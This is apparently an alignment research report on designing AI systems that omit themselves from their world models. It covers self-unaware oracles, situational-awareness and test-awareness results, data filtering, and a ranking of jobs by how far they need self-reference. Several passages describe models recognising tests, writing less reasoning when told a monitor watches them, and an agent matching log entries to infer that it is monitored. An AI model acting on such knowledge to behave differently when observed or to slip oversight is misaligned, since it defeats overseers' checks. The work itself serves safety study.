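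Suppose the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and reads a news story about an AI project on that same supercomputer. It would learn that the project exists and what it is for. According to Byrnes, it won't conclude that the project is itself, because its world model contains nothing for "itself" to refer to. He compares this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", and claims that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person view. Lewis's two gods, who don't know which god they are, illustrate the same claim.

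People use the oracle by asking it for predictions, such as the most likely scenario in which somebody cures cancer within ten years. If the oracle describes a scientist who combines two therapies, people can then combine them. The oracle writes its answer to a disk without knowing that it does.

Once the cure is in the news, the oracle reads about a famous oracle in Mexico, perhaps including its source code, and models it as it would any other machine. If people then ask about Alzheimer's disease, it may predict that the scientists in Mexico will get the cure from their oracle. Byrnes would avoid this by asking for a scenario in which the scientists have no access to any AI oracle.

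Byrnes thought the oracle could help improve its own design, as long as people asked in the third person. They would show it a description of such an oracle, or a video of one at work, and ask how scientists might improve this type of system. Unlike the behaviorist genie, Byrnes's oracle would keep all its knowledge about this type of system and lack only self-locating knowledge.

Byrnes called the post brainstorming and later corrected two of his examples. He had first classed as self-unaware any fixed calculation that takes no new input while it runs, but withdrew this because it didn't fit the definition he used elsewhere. He had also claimed that an unlimited computer searching for the best way to predict the internet would not arrive at a world model that included itself. He then realised that the question was what the program selected by the search would represent, which was "not so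 obvious". The second correction matters more for real systems, because training is also a search, and developers don't write the resulting model themselves.

Byrnes restricted his proposal to predictors in a footnote. He expected that a self-unaware agent would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to that model, unless there was a trick he hadn't thought of. So he did not expect the proposal to work for an agent like the one in the payment repair.

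### Whether anyone could build it or check it

The main objection came from a commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, who agreed that such an oracle would probably be safe but wrote that "we have no idea how to do this". A predictor is often more accurate if it accounts for its own effect on the world, so training for accurate predictions may produce an unintended self-model. The commenter also didn't see how anyone could tell in advance whether a system would have one.

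Byrnes replied that designers could keep information about the system's own workings separate from its world model, much as computer security keeps one program from reading another's secrets. But such a barrier can leak information in unexpected places. In a later post, Byrnes gives the example of a computer that takes longer to read a 1 from memory than a 0. If the predictor has access to timing information, it will use the delay to guess hidden digits, and so learn something about the machine it runs on that no document mentioned.

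Designers could instead remove every trace of the system from its data. A commenter who had worked for an advertising company was pessimistic about this too. The company had removed personal details from its data thoroughly enough to meet the European legal standard, and later found that it could still narrow any customer down to about three people.

One commenter also questioned whether ignorance of itself would make a system safe, recalling a program that won a contest by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same computer ran out, although it knew nothing about them. Byrnes answered that a system that stumbles on a harmful trick and then repeats it is much easier to control than one that plans it. This seems right for a predictor with few ways to act, but an agent that learns by trial and error on a live server could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed.

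Sixteen days later, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), Byrnes called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary". He now thought other restrictions would make an oracle safe enough. Engineers would choose all the training data in advance and stop training before anyone asked a question. The oracle would only answer questions, and people would ask only about imagined worlds without advanced AI.

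He had also noticed that cutting off a system's information about how it came to believe something may make its world model worse, because that information is useful. For example, a system that can't distinguish a figure it read from one it estimated doesn't know which to check again. A note he later added to the post says that he is no longer excited about this direction, meaning oracles trained purely by prediction, whether or not they know about themselves.

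### The argument about the Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019, users of the AI Alignment Forum debated whether a predictor would come to recognise itself without being designed to. Their example was the Predict-O-Matic, a prediction machine from a story by Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that the machine would probably be a "dualist". Its world model might include a thing called the Predict-O-Matic that makes accurate predictions, but it would treat that thing like any other. He thought somebody would have to write special code to give the machine an "ego". He offered the prize for a good argument that something would go wrong with such a machine.

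Evan Hubinger (evhub) replied that training favours simple models. If a predictor kept its description of the Predict-O-Matic separate from the machinery that makes its predictions, it would store the same information twice. A simpler model would use the same machinery for both, which would amount to having an ego.

John_Maxwell answered that people don't understand brains just because they are brains, and that the program zip doesn't compress its own source code especially well just because it is zip. Hubinger pointed out that in a model like GPT-2, nearly all the information about how to make predictions comes from training, so training can simplify it. John_Maxwell's last example was that someone who sees several staplers can assume they all work the same way without believing they are all one stapler.

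Hubinger's argument is a good reason to expect a predictor to be good at predicting systems like itself, since it can reuse its own machinery. But this only gives it knowledge about a type of system. If it reads about ten oracles that share its design, it can predict all ten this way without knowing which of them it is.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, argued that training would push a predictor to account for its own influence if its predictions affect the events used to score them. A model that does this will predict better, and training tends to keep the models that predict best. He agreed that this probably won't happen if the predictor can't influence its training data and training then stops, a condition much like Byrnes's restriction on training data.

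However, a predictor can adapt to its own influence without knowing that it has any. Suppose it forecasts the number of visitors to a beach. Without a forecast, 1,000 people would come, but for every four visitors in the published forecast, one person stays at home to avoid the crowd. A forecast of 1,000 therefore brings only 750. If the predictor uses each day's attendance as the next day's forecast, it then forecasts 750 and about 813 people come, then about 797, then 801. The forecasts soon settle at 800, and 800 people come each day. Demski made a similar point in the debate, using the example of a person who tends to do whatever the machine predicts. Correct forecasts of this kind therefore do not prove that a predictor recognises itself.

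### What tests of real models show

*Me, Myself, and AI* (2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, the first large set of questions testing what language models know about themselves. It has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Some ask a model to recognise text it has written, predict its own behaviour, tell an internal test from real use, or follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is. All 16 models tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks.

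These models are now long out of date, but it is still useful to compare the base models, which have only learned to predict text, with the chat models, which have had further training as assistants. Chat models did better than their base versions on the questions about themselves but not on tests of general knowledge. The further training therefore seems to have added knowledge about the model rather than about the world. This fits Byrnes's view that a system doesn't learn which part of the world it is from reading about the world. Base models also beat chance, so the comparison doesn't show that they know nothing about themselves. Some of the chat models' advantage may come from memorised answers to questions such as "What are you?".

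Later tests give agents tasks to complete. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, describes eleven challenges. In one, an agent's settings let it write only a little at a time, but its task needs a longer text. The agent isn't told about the limit, so it has to discover this about itself. Models available up to mid-2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1, passed three of the eleven challenges, although succeeding in just over 20% of attempts was enough to pass. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case found these tests only weakly informative about situational awareness. The results are also more than a year old, so they are little guide to the models of late 2026.

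More recent figures exist for one kind of self-locating knowledge, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The thought "this is a test" contains no "I", but "this" refers to the model's own situation. Developers look for such thoughts in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model, gives results from two sources.

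| Setting | Model | Share of runs in which the reasoning mentions a test |
|---|---|---|
| Real coding work at OpenAI | Several models | 0.76% |
| Simulation of that work | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulation of that work | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo Research's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo Research's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo Research's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

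For the simulation, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had each model redo the last part of every task while another model simulated the computer's responses. The 0.76% is a false-alarm rate, because those runs were real work. It came from a mixture of models, so it doesn't show that Astra is about thirteen times more likely to suspect a test when there is one. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested for deception and sabotage in six artificial environments, which may be easier to recognise as tests.

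A model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI checked for this in the simulation. Overall, Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded all tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra received about 57% fewer, so the mentions of tests in its written thoughts don't explain its better behaviour. Apollo was more cautious about its own results. It thought the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence in either direction, because Astra recognised the tests so often and Apollo had only three days.

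The true rates may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. According to OpenAI, Astra has much more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and can do more without one. OpenAI also tracks a broader habit called metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. OpenAI uses it to mean any reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario given to the model. For example, on some extremely difficult hacking tasks, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was impossible on purpose.

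OpenAI also found that, in one evaluation, simply telling Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought could make it write disproportionately less. Either Astra applied the information to its own reasoning, or something in its training had the same effect. But because OpenAI told Astra about the monitor directly, the finding doesn't show whether Astra would react the same way after reading that companies monitor the reasoning of models in general.

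### Removing knowledge by training

Removing the relevant texts before training is more thorough than withholding details from an agent's instructions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with dangerous biology. The researchers filtered out documents that might help someone make a biological weapon and trained several models from scratch on the rest. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

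The filtered models knew little about the dangerous subject, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also substantially resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of text. By this measure, filtering did more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for instance after a search tool had found it.

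This last finding matters most for self-omission. An agent that designs batteries has little reason to read about viruses, so biology filtered out of its training data may well stay out of its prompts too. But an agent that repairs servers or trains models reads about computers, accounts and AI systems as part of its work. Even if its training data had never mentioned that companies monitor AI agents, it might learn this from the first log it opened.

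Filtering also suits AI research poorly, because removing knowledge of the type would mean removing most text about language models, and the resulting agent would be useless for studying them. Self-locating knowledge is hard to filter for the opposite reason, since there is hardly any text to remove. Documents written before a model exists can describe models like it, but the model can't learn from them that it is the one they describe. If the comparison between base and chat models is a guide, much of this knowledge comes from later training as an assistant. A developer could leave out the examples in which the assistant talks about what it is. *Deep Ignorance* didn't test this, and its results for biology don't show how much a model trained this way would still infer about itself.

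*Connecting the Dots* (2024) gives some reason to think that an AI might work out quite a lot that its training data doesn't state. In the Paris experiment, the training documents gave only distances between the unnamed city and known ones, but the model could later answer other questions about the city. Other models saw only pairs of numbers produced by an unstated rule. If the rule was "triple the number and add two", the pairs would include 1 and 5, and 2 and 8. The models could often state such a rule and apply it backwards, so that 20 leads to 6. They did all this without writing out any reasoning that someone could inspect.

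A filter that removes every sentence about how a laboratory monitors "model 7" may still fail if bug reports, job advertisements and research papers together imply the same information. Models' ability to make such inferences was unreliable, particularly when smaller models had to learn complicated structures, but newer models are presumably better at it.

In the Paris experiment, the model connected a label for an unnamed city with a city it already knew. The study didn't test the different step of connecting "model 7" with itself. Berglund and colleagues came closer with their fictitious chatbot Pangolin, but their prompts indicated which chatbot the model should be. A direct test could use two copies of a model. One copy would learn from scattered hints that companies monitor models of a certain design, and the other would not. Both would then do the same job, with prompts that didn't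 identify the model. If only the first copy behaved as if someone were watching, it would have recognised itself as a model of that design without being told.

### From "systems like this are monitored" to "I am monitored"

A system needs two premises to conclude that somebody monitors it. The first, that people monitor the AI systems in a certain place, is ordinary third-person knowledge, which is hard to keep from anything that works on AI or computers. The second, that it is one of those systems, is the premise Byrnes wanted to leave out.

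A predictor that learns from fixed data and answers third-person questions doesn't need the second premise. Its forecasts about AI systems, including systems of its own design, are the same whether or not it knows that it is one of them. There is then no obvious reason for training to supply the premise, unless some leak like the slow memory makes it useful, so the predictor could go a long time without taking the step. But developers usually train language models to say that they are language models, and prompts often begin by telling the model what it is. Both practices give the model the second premise directly, so a developer who wants self-omission would first have to stop them.

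An agent can find the second premise by itself. Suppose a cluster has 200 accounts, and five of them run a command in any given second. The agent can read a log that lists the time and account for each command, but not its text. It runs a command and finds five accounts in the log for that second, one of which must be its own. When it runs another command a few minutes later, each of the other four accounts has only about a 2% chance of appearing again, so there is a 92% chance that only one account appears both times. If the log also shows the text of each command, one command is usually enough. The agent may need the log anyway to check whether a repair worked, so it can do this without being curious about itself.

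As with Yudkowsky's basement, the agent may end up with a substitute for the model of itself that it lacks. For example, it might believe that somebody records what repair-3 does, and that repair-3 acts whenever a command appears in the conversation. These beliefs are as useful for planning as "I am monitored", but someone who searched the agent's reasoning for references to itself would miss them. An engineer could keep the agent from discovering this by hiding the log and every other visible effect of the agent's commands, but then the agent couldn't tell whether its repair had worked.

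## Work that can be done without self-reference

An agent that can see the effects of its commands will often find its own account among them. A designer who wants the agent to keep leaving itself out of its model of the world should therefore look for jobs unrelated to AI that don't require acting on a computer. Several safety proposals assume that enough valuable work of this kind exists.

### STEM AI and the case for leaving people out

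*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its inner workings to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. Like the behaviorist genie, it would have no models of people, so it would be much less able to deceive them.

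Hubinger thinks STEM AI could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI by solving problems such as protein folding. But a model limited to its own subject could still create another model without that limit. For example, if someone asks it for the best way to predict the properties of crystals, it might answer with a program that learns from whatever data people give it. Hubinger also points out that STEM AI is the only one of the 11 proposals that can't help with alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), because its safety comes from not modeling people. Its inventions might even make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer.

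*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives several reasons for building AI systems that don't model people. One is that people can check a system's work more reliably if the system doesn't model them. The paper's example is an AI that designs a city's public transport. Suppose half of its designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of approved designs are good. If the system learns what reviewers like, and they then approve 60% of its bad designs, only 60% of approved designs are good.

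Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving people out is difficult. A transport system is for people, so it is hard to state the task without describing them. Even abstract puzzles reveal a little about whoever wrote them. If an AI system has no model of what people want, somebody has to specify every task completely, and such specifications usually miss something people care about.

Training data is another obstacle. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a generated virtual world to be much less likely to form models of people than one trained on human text and video. Developers have mostly trained on human data instead. In The Decoder's *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*, Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's science team, says that GPT-5.2 has "read substantially every paper written in the last 30 years". Those papers include much research on AI.

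### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI would not need such narrow training data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes it as a system that takes a question and a possible answer, and returns the probability that the answer is right. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same question always gets the same result. People avoid mentioning the AI in their questions. When they can't, they ask about an imagined world in which its answers have no effect.

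Such a system could even help choose experiments, with no step depending on a fact about the AI. Suppose a drug has failed, and it is equally likely that the liver breaks it down or that it never enters the cells. A test certain to give a different result under each explanation provides one bit of information. One that points to the right explanation 90% of the time provides about 0.53 bits, and one that gives the same result either way provides none. The proposal is to favour experiments that provide more information, which people could then carry out.

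However, a user could easily turn the system into an agent by asking what an agent would do to reach a certain goal, having other software carry out the answer, and including the results in the next question. The 2025 paper warns that this could give the system situational awareness.

A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), makes a formal argument that the part of the system that produces the probabilities is safe. Separate code that people can audit handles searches and tools, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement by LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project.

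This predictor can forecast the effects of its own published predictions, which it treats like other events in the world. It therefore has third-person knowledge of itself, as Byrnes's oracle would after reading about the supercomputer in Mexico. Its safety is supposed to come from its training rather than from ignorance of itself. Developers never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what its predictions caused.

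The main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible predictors that do equally well on the training objective, measured before training has favoured some over others. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in ten million and C were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which training does nothing to encourage. Their argument doesn't cover misuse, prompt injection or agents built on top of the predictor. It also relies on an early step that separates facts from mere claims, for which they give requirements but no finished algorithm.

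### Mathematics, proteins, weather and scans

Several kinds of valuable work already involve neither kind of self-reference. In each job below, no fact about the system would change the best answer. The last column gives a related job in which some fact about the system would change it.

| Job | What the system receives | What it returns | Related job that is harder to separate from the system |
|---|---|---|---|
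| Proving a theorem | The statement to prove | A proof | Deciding how long to pursue each idea |
| Predicting a protein's shape | Its sequence of building blocks | The position of each atom | Choosing which proteins to test on a limited budget |
| Forecasting the weather | The recent state of the atmosphere | Its state some hours later | Forecasting how many people a storm will injure |
| Reading a medical scan | The image | Suspicious areas and a risk score | Forecasting survival, when the forecast affects treatment |

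Narrow systems have done very well at three of these jobs. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. By 2023, the company's materials system, GNoME, had proposed about 380,000 new crystals that should be stable, though people still have to make and test them. GraphCast, from the same year, forecasts the weather ten days ahead in under a minute. It uses each prediction as the input for the next, but it doesn't have to represent where those inputs came from. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, published in 2025, radiologists with AI support found 29% more breast cancers and had 44% less reading to do.

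The most striking recent results are in mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 that would explain much about how prime numbers are distributed. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reported the proof before other mathematicians had checked it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the work took about six weeks, with Alpöge suggesting directions and Claude developing the arguments. The proof, which Alpöge doesn't yet fully understand, has about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. The Lean community and the volunteers who maintain its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day, and several independent checking programs accepted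 it.

No step of that proof depends on what Claude is. But Claude is a general model that knows a great deal about AI, so the result doesn't show that a system without this knowledge could have found the proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists several narrower provers, such as AlphaProof, which learned from a reward for each completed proof. It also lists general coding agents that work with Lean, including an extended version of Claude Code. Even in mathematics, then, a laboratory may have to choose between the best results and self-omission.

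### How a general agent brings the setting back

Suppose a general agent has to find an enzyme that still works at 60°C. Enzymes have nothing to do with AI, so the job has no subject self-reference. But simulating all 10,000 candidates would take 1,000 hours, at six minutes each. If the agent's account may use only 200 hours, it can simulate 2,000 candidates, so it should first use a quicker method to discard the least promising. The account may also lack access to a database, and a supplier may reject an order for DNA. The agent therefore needs to know its budget and permissions, much like the agent that repaired the payment service.

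The same can happen in pure mathematics. РБК-Україна's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів*, citing TechCrunch, describes a run in which an Anthropic employee without special mathematical training asked a model to prove a conjecture. The model managed the work by itself for a day and a half. It tried 650 ideas, used 60 subagents and produced 31 million tokens, or about 48,000 per idea. According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, OpenAI used about 10,000 cooperating agents for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A person or a model has to divide such work among the agents and decide when to give up on an idea. These decisions depend on the available time and computing power, which are unrelated to the theorem.

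### Problem in, answer out

A fixed interface can keep details of the system's setting out of its task. Software presents one problem at a time in a set format and accepts answers only in a set format. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) illustrates this with a very simple example in Lean. The prover receives two numbers, a and b, the assumption that a = b, and the goal of proving b = a. It writes a proof step that swaps the two sides of the equation, and Lean checks it. If the step is wrong, the software can request another, and it can stop after a fixed number of attempts.

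The prover never runs a command, so it is never refused access, and the software manages the budget. The enzyme job could work similarly. Software could rank the 10,000 candidates with a quick method, send the best 2,000 to a narrow predictor, and return a list of the most stable. Only the software would then need the facts about the account, as with the credential broker.

A fixed interface doesn't remove what a general model already knows, so the model may still know that it is a language model and suspect that someone is testing it. The interface only ensures that the job gives the model no use for this knowledge and no new facts about its surroundings. To leave itself out more completely, the model would also have to be narrow.

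Someone also has to check that the system is answering the right question. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists then checked that the Lean code stated the intended problem. They accepted the proof but didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. The two versions of a proof may not match. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge finds that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof, though Hansen thinks the code is probably a correct solution.

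A fixed interface can be a drawback on jobs that last for days, because each question depends on earlier answers. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedical research with mathematics, where checking an answer costs almost nothing. A biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, and the research may require reasoning over days to months.

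If a person needs an hour to read each result and write the next question, that hour adds less than 1% to a round with a week-long laboratory test, but makes a round with a five-minute simulation take 13 times as long. Slow laboratory work may therefore suit a fixed interface better than fast work on a computer, unless software can pass on the results automatically, as it does with Lean.

The person also has to foresee what information the system will need. Suppose a promising enzyme shows no activity because a freezer broke down overnight. A system that receives only the words "no activity" will discard the enzyme. An agent with access to the laboratory's records could look up the freezer's temperature.

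Including a record of earlier work in each question would help. Zitnik suggests that AI should keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. Such a record can avoid referring to the system if it is worded as "Design 14 stopped working at 55°C", which is only about an enzyme, rather than "your last design failed", which is also about the system. Even a carefully worded record gives the system some of the memory that the Scientist AI was designed to lack.

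### Designing the chips that run AI

Designing a chip for AI systems is a borderline case. Most of the work concerns wires, heat and timing, but the designer also needs to know what kind of calculations the chip will do. Suppose the chip will spend 90% of its time multiplying large tables of numbers. Doubling the speed of the multiplication would cut the total time to 55% of what it was, while doubling the speed of everything else would cut it only to 95%.

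The 90% figure is a fact about AI systems, and the design will be much worse without it, but an engineer can put the number in the specification without mentioning AI. The best design is also the same whether or not the designing system, or its successor, will one day run on the chip. Subject self-reference can therefore be removed with little loss. Checking a finished design takes even less knowledge. e15 reports that companies hope to sell AI that can guarantee a chip behaves as specified, a task much like proving a property of a program.

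The job changes if the chip has to include a safeguard, such as a circuit that records which AI systems the chip runs. To design this circuit well, someone has to consider how an AI system might get around it. An agent that does so will learn how people plan to control systems of its kind, and leaving out the word "AI" won't hide much here. The company could give this circuit to a human team and let the agent design the rest.

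### Forecasts that change what they predict

Weather forecasts don't affect the weather, but many other forecasts affect what they predict. A system that predicts beach attendance could adapt to its own influence by using each day's attendance as the next day's forecast. This doesn't work for an event that happens only once, so the forecaster has to work out its forecast's effect in advance.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the figure is below 30%, customers leave their money in the bank, and the chance of failure is 5%. If the figure is 30% or more, they withdraw it, and the chance is 90%. A forecast of 40% would therefore be wrong, but forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be right. A system that aims only at accuracy has no reason to prefer one to the other.

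In other cases no forecast is right. Suppose a traffic service publishes the chance of a jam on a certain road. If drivers hear 50% or more, so many avoid the road that the chance falls to 10%. If they hear a lower figure, the chance is 80%. Publishing either 10% or 80% therefore makes the other figure the true one. The most accurate forecast, just under 50%, is still wrong by about 30 percentage points.

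The 2025 plan for the Scientist AI would avoid the problem by having the AI predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. If people who hear nothing act as they do after a low forecast, the answers are 5% for the bank and 80% for the road. The 80% forecast is correct if nobody sees it, but would be badly wrong once drivers heard it. In the 2026 version, the predictor can estimate what would happen after each possible forecast. Separate software then chooses which forecast to publish, using explicit rules that people can audit. If several forecasts would be right, it can choose the safest, and if none would be, it can choose one with a small error.

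When a forecast can affect its own outcome, as a forecast of a bank's failure can, the forecaster has to account for that effect. It can do so in the third person, without identifying the forecast as its own. Even so, the choice between forecasting 5% and 90% largely decides whether the bank survives, so a system that makes this choice is acting on the world even if it only ever outputs a number.

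## Ranking valuable kinds of work by how far self-reference can be avoided

A developer who wants to sell a self-omitting system has to decide what work to build it for. To do that, they need to compare jobs as different as proving theorems and repairing servers, and know roughly how much money each involves. The ranking below covers 14 kinds of work. The grades are this report's own judgement, and the economic weights come from published figures.

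### How to build the ranking

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to choose the jobs. This OpenAI benchmark contains 1,320 tasks that professionals based on their own work. It draws on the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it covers the occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of tasks are digital. Workers in these 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

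This method favours large occupations. Mathematicians would never qualify, because US employers employ only about 2,000 of them. The ranking therefore combines some large office occupations with smaller fields where AI is already useful or where self-reference is hardest to avoid.

We grade each kind of work by applying the earlier test to a typical job twice, once for subject self-reference and once for setting self-reference. The grades are "none", "small loss", "large loss" and "not removable". The two middle grades split the earlier category "removable with a loss". An occupation gets the grade of its hardest common task.

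In accounting, an agent might compare a company's ledger with its bank statement and prepare the missing payments. The subject grade is "none" because what belongs in the ledger does not depend on facts about AI systems. Whoever enters a payment should not also approve it, so it matters which entries are the agent's own. But ordinary accounting software can block the approval without telling the agent why, so the setting grade is "small loss".

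The initial grades are for an agent that finishes the job in minutes, uses ordinary tools on a computer, and has human colleagues and customers. The worse of its two grades determines where a kind of work ranks, because either kind of self-reference can prevent self-omission. The other grade breaks ties, and kinds of work with the same two grades share a position.

Even plain office work rarely gets "none" for its setting under these assumptions. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt for agents that produce documents, slides and spreadsheets. They instructed the agent to leave its files in its container (the closed-off computing environment it works in), to install missing programs itself, and to report anything it couldn't finish for lack of internet access. They also asked it to rate its confidence in its submission from 0 to 100. The prompt raised the agent's win rate in comparisons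 by 5 percentage points, but most of the prompt is about checking the layout, so the gain is only weak evidence of how much these facts helped.

### What the work is worth

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the number of employees and their mean pay for about 830 US occupations in May 2025. Multiplying the two gives an occupation's wage bill. For software developers, it is

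1,687,890 workers × $148,100 = $249,976,509,000,

or about $250 billion a year. The same calculation for all occupations (155,495,730 workers at $69,770) gives $10.85 trillion, so developers earn about 2.3% of all wages. The wage bills in the table use the occupation in brackets, which is sometimes only a rough match. "Computer and information research scientists", for example, includes many people who don't work on AI.

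| Position | Kind of work | Subject | Setting | Main reason | Yearly US wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal mathematics (mathematicians) | None | None | Software checks the proof, whoever wrote it | $0.3 billion |
| 2–6 | Molecular design (biochemists and biophysicists) | None | Small loss | Simulations use up a budget that software can manage | $4.4 billion |
| 2–6 | Mechanical design (mechanical engineers) | None | Small loss | The agent needs access to design files and simulation programs | $34 billion |
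| 2–6 | Scientific data analysis (medical scientists) | None | Small loss | Memory limits and access to data affect the choice of method | $20 billion |
| 2–6 | Accounting (accountants and auditors) | None | Small loss | Whoever enters a payment should not approve it | $137 billion |
| 2–6 | Law (lawyers) | None | Small loss | An agent that has worked for one side should not advise the other | $140 billion |
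| 7–9 | Chip design (computer hardware engineers) | Small loss | Small loss | A specification can state what an AI chip will calculate | $12 billion |
| 7–9 | Financial analysis (financial and investment analysts) | Small loss | Small loss | AI traders may all react alike, and a published forecast can move prices | $42 billion |
| 7–9 | Customer service (customer service representatives) | Small loss | Small loss | Customers ask whether they are talking to a machine, and what it can approve | One of the ten largest occupations, at $46,590 per worker |
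| 10–11 | Software development (software developers) | None | Large loss | Installing and monitoring live programs depends on the agent's rights | $250 billion |
| 10–11 | Management (general and operations managers) | None | Large loss | A manager must know what it may decide and what it has promised | $473 billion |
| 12 | Cloud operations (network and computer systems administrators) | Small loss | Not removable | The agent has to plan repairs around its limits | $33 billion |
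| 13–14 | Cybersecurity (information security analysts) | Large loss | Not removable | The intruder may be an AI agent, and tests must stay within their scope | $25 billion |
| 13–14 | AI research (computer and information research scientists) | Not removable | Large loss | The agent studies AI systems and may have to judge its own answers | $5.7 billion |

In this table, "not removable" applies to knowledge of the agent's limits in cloud operations and cybersecurity, and to knowledge of its type in AI research. It never applies to self-locating knowledge, so a design that excludes only the thought "that system is me" could attempt all 14 kinds of work, with losses that grow towards the bottom of the table. A design like the behaviorist genie, which also excludes detailed models of AI minds, would have to give up AI research and probably the part of cybersecurity that protects AI agents.

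The grades for scientific data analysis and customer service may look too strict. Researchers increasingly analyze data with agents that run programs on it, even though the work seems as abstract as mathematics. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*, Anthropic's study of 207,049 sessions found that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and 48.1% of those in Claude Code. Such an agent can run out of memory or lack permission to open a file. In customer service, which also seems simple, an agent that promises a $200 refund when it can approve only $50 makes the customer angrier. A rule such as "offer refunds up to $50" is enough to prevent this.

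Wages are a reasonable weight for work that AI might take over. A working paper by economists at Anthropic and elsewhere, described in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model, Published Days Apart* (2026), also counts automated tasks by their wage bill. But the official figures leave out the self-employed and partners in unincorporated firms, so the true figure for law is higher. Wages also don't measure what a result is worth to everyone else. By this measure, a year of all US mathematics is worth less than a day of management, for which wages are about $1.3 billion a day ($473 billion a year).

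### Software developers, task by task

Software development ranks tenth or eleventh because of its hardest tasks, but a company doesn't have to give an agent every task in the occupation. O*NET OnLine, a US government database of occupations, lists 17 tasks for software developers. If the software isn't an AI system, the subject grade is "none" for all 17, but the setting grade varies by task.

| Tasks | Number | Setting | Reason |
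|---|---|---|---|
| Designing software, planning a new system, setting performance standards, choosing hardware, training users | 5 | None | The best result depends on the software and the people who use it |
| Judging feasibility, testing, correcting errors, handling data, writing reports, and three kinds of consultation | 8 | Small loss | The harness or a specification can supply the few relevant facts |
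| Monitoring equipment, coordinating installation, and two overlapping kinds of supervision | 4 | Large loss | The agent acts on live systems, or divides work between itself and others |

Judging feasibility involves more self-reference than it appears to. Suppose a customer wants a new payment page by Friday. A human developer would need two weeks and an agent two hours, so whether the deadline is feasible depends on who will write the page. An agent that expects to write it needs to know its own speed. A manager can supply this information without mentioning the agent, by stating that pages of this kind take about two hours here.

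Self-reference is harder to avoid in supervision. An agent that assigns ten jobs to a team has to know which jobs to keep for itself, so it has to know that it belongs to the team and what it does badly. A person or a fixed rule could assign the jobs instead, but the company would then lose much of the benefit of having an agent as supervisor.

If developers spent equal time on all 17 tasks, the four hardest would account for $59 billion of their wages and the other 13 for $191 billion, though the real division is surely uneven. A modest restriction is enough to improve the grade. An agent that writes and tests programs on a copy, while people install them and assign the work, gets "none" and "small loss", the same as accounting.

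This assumes ordinary software. If the program is an AI agent, designing, testing and correcting it require knowledge of AI agents, and the work belongs with AI research. The boundary between ordinary software and AI agents is becoming harder to draw, since developers now put language models into many ordinary products.

### Testing the ranking

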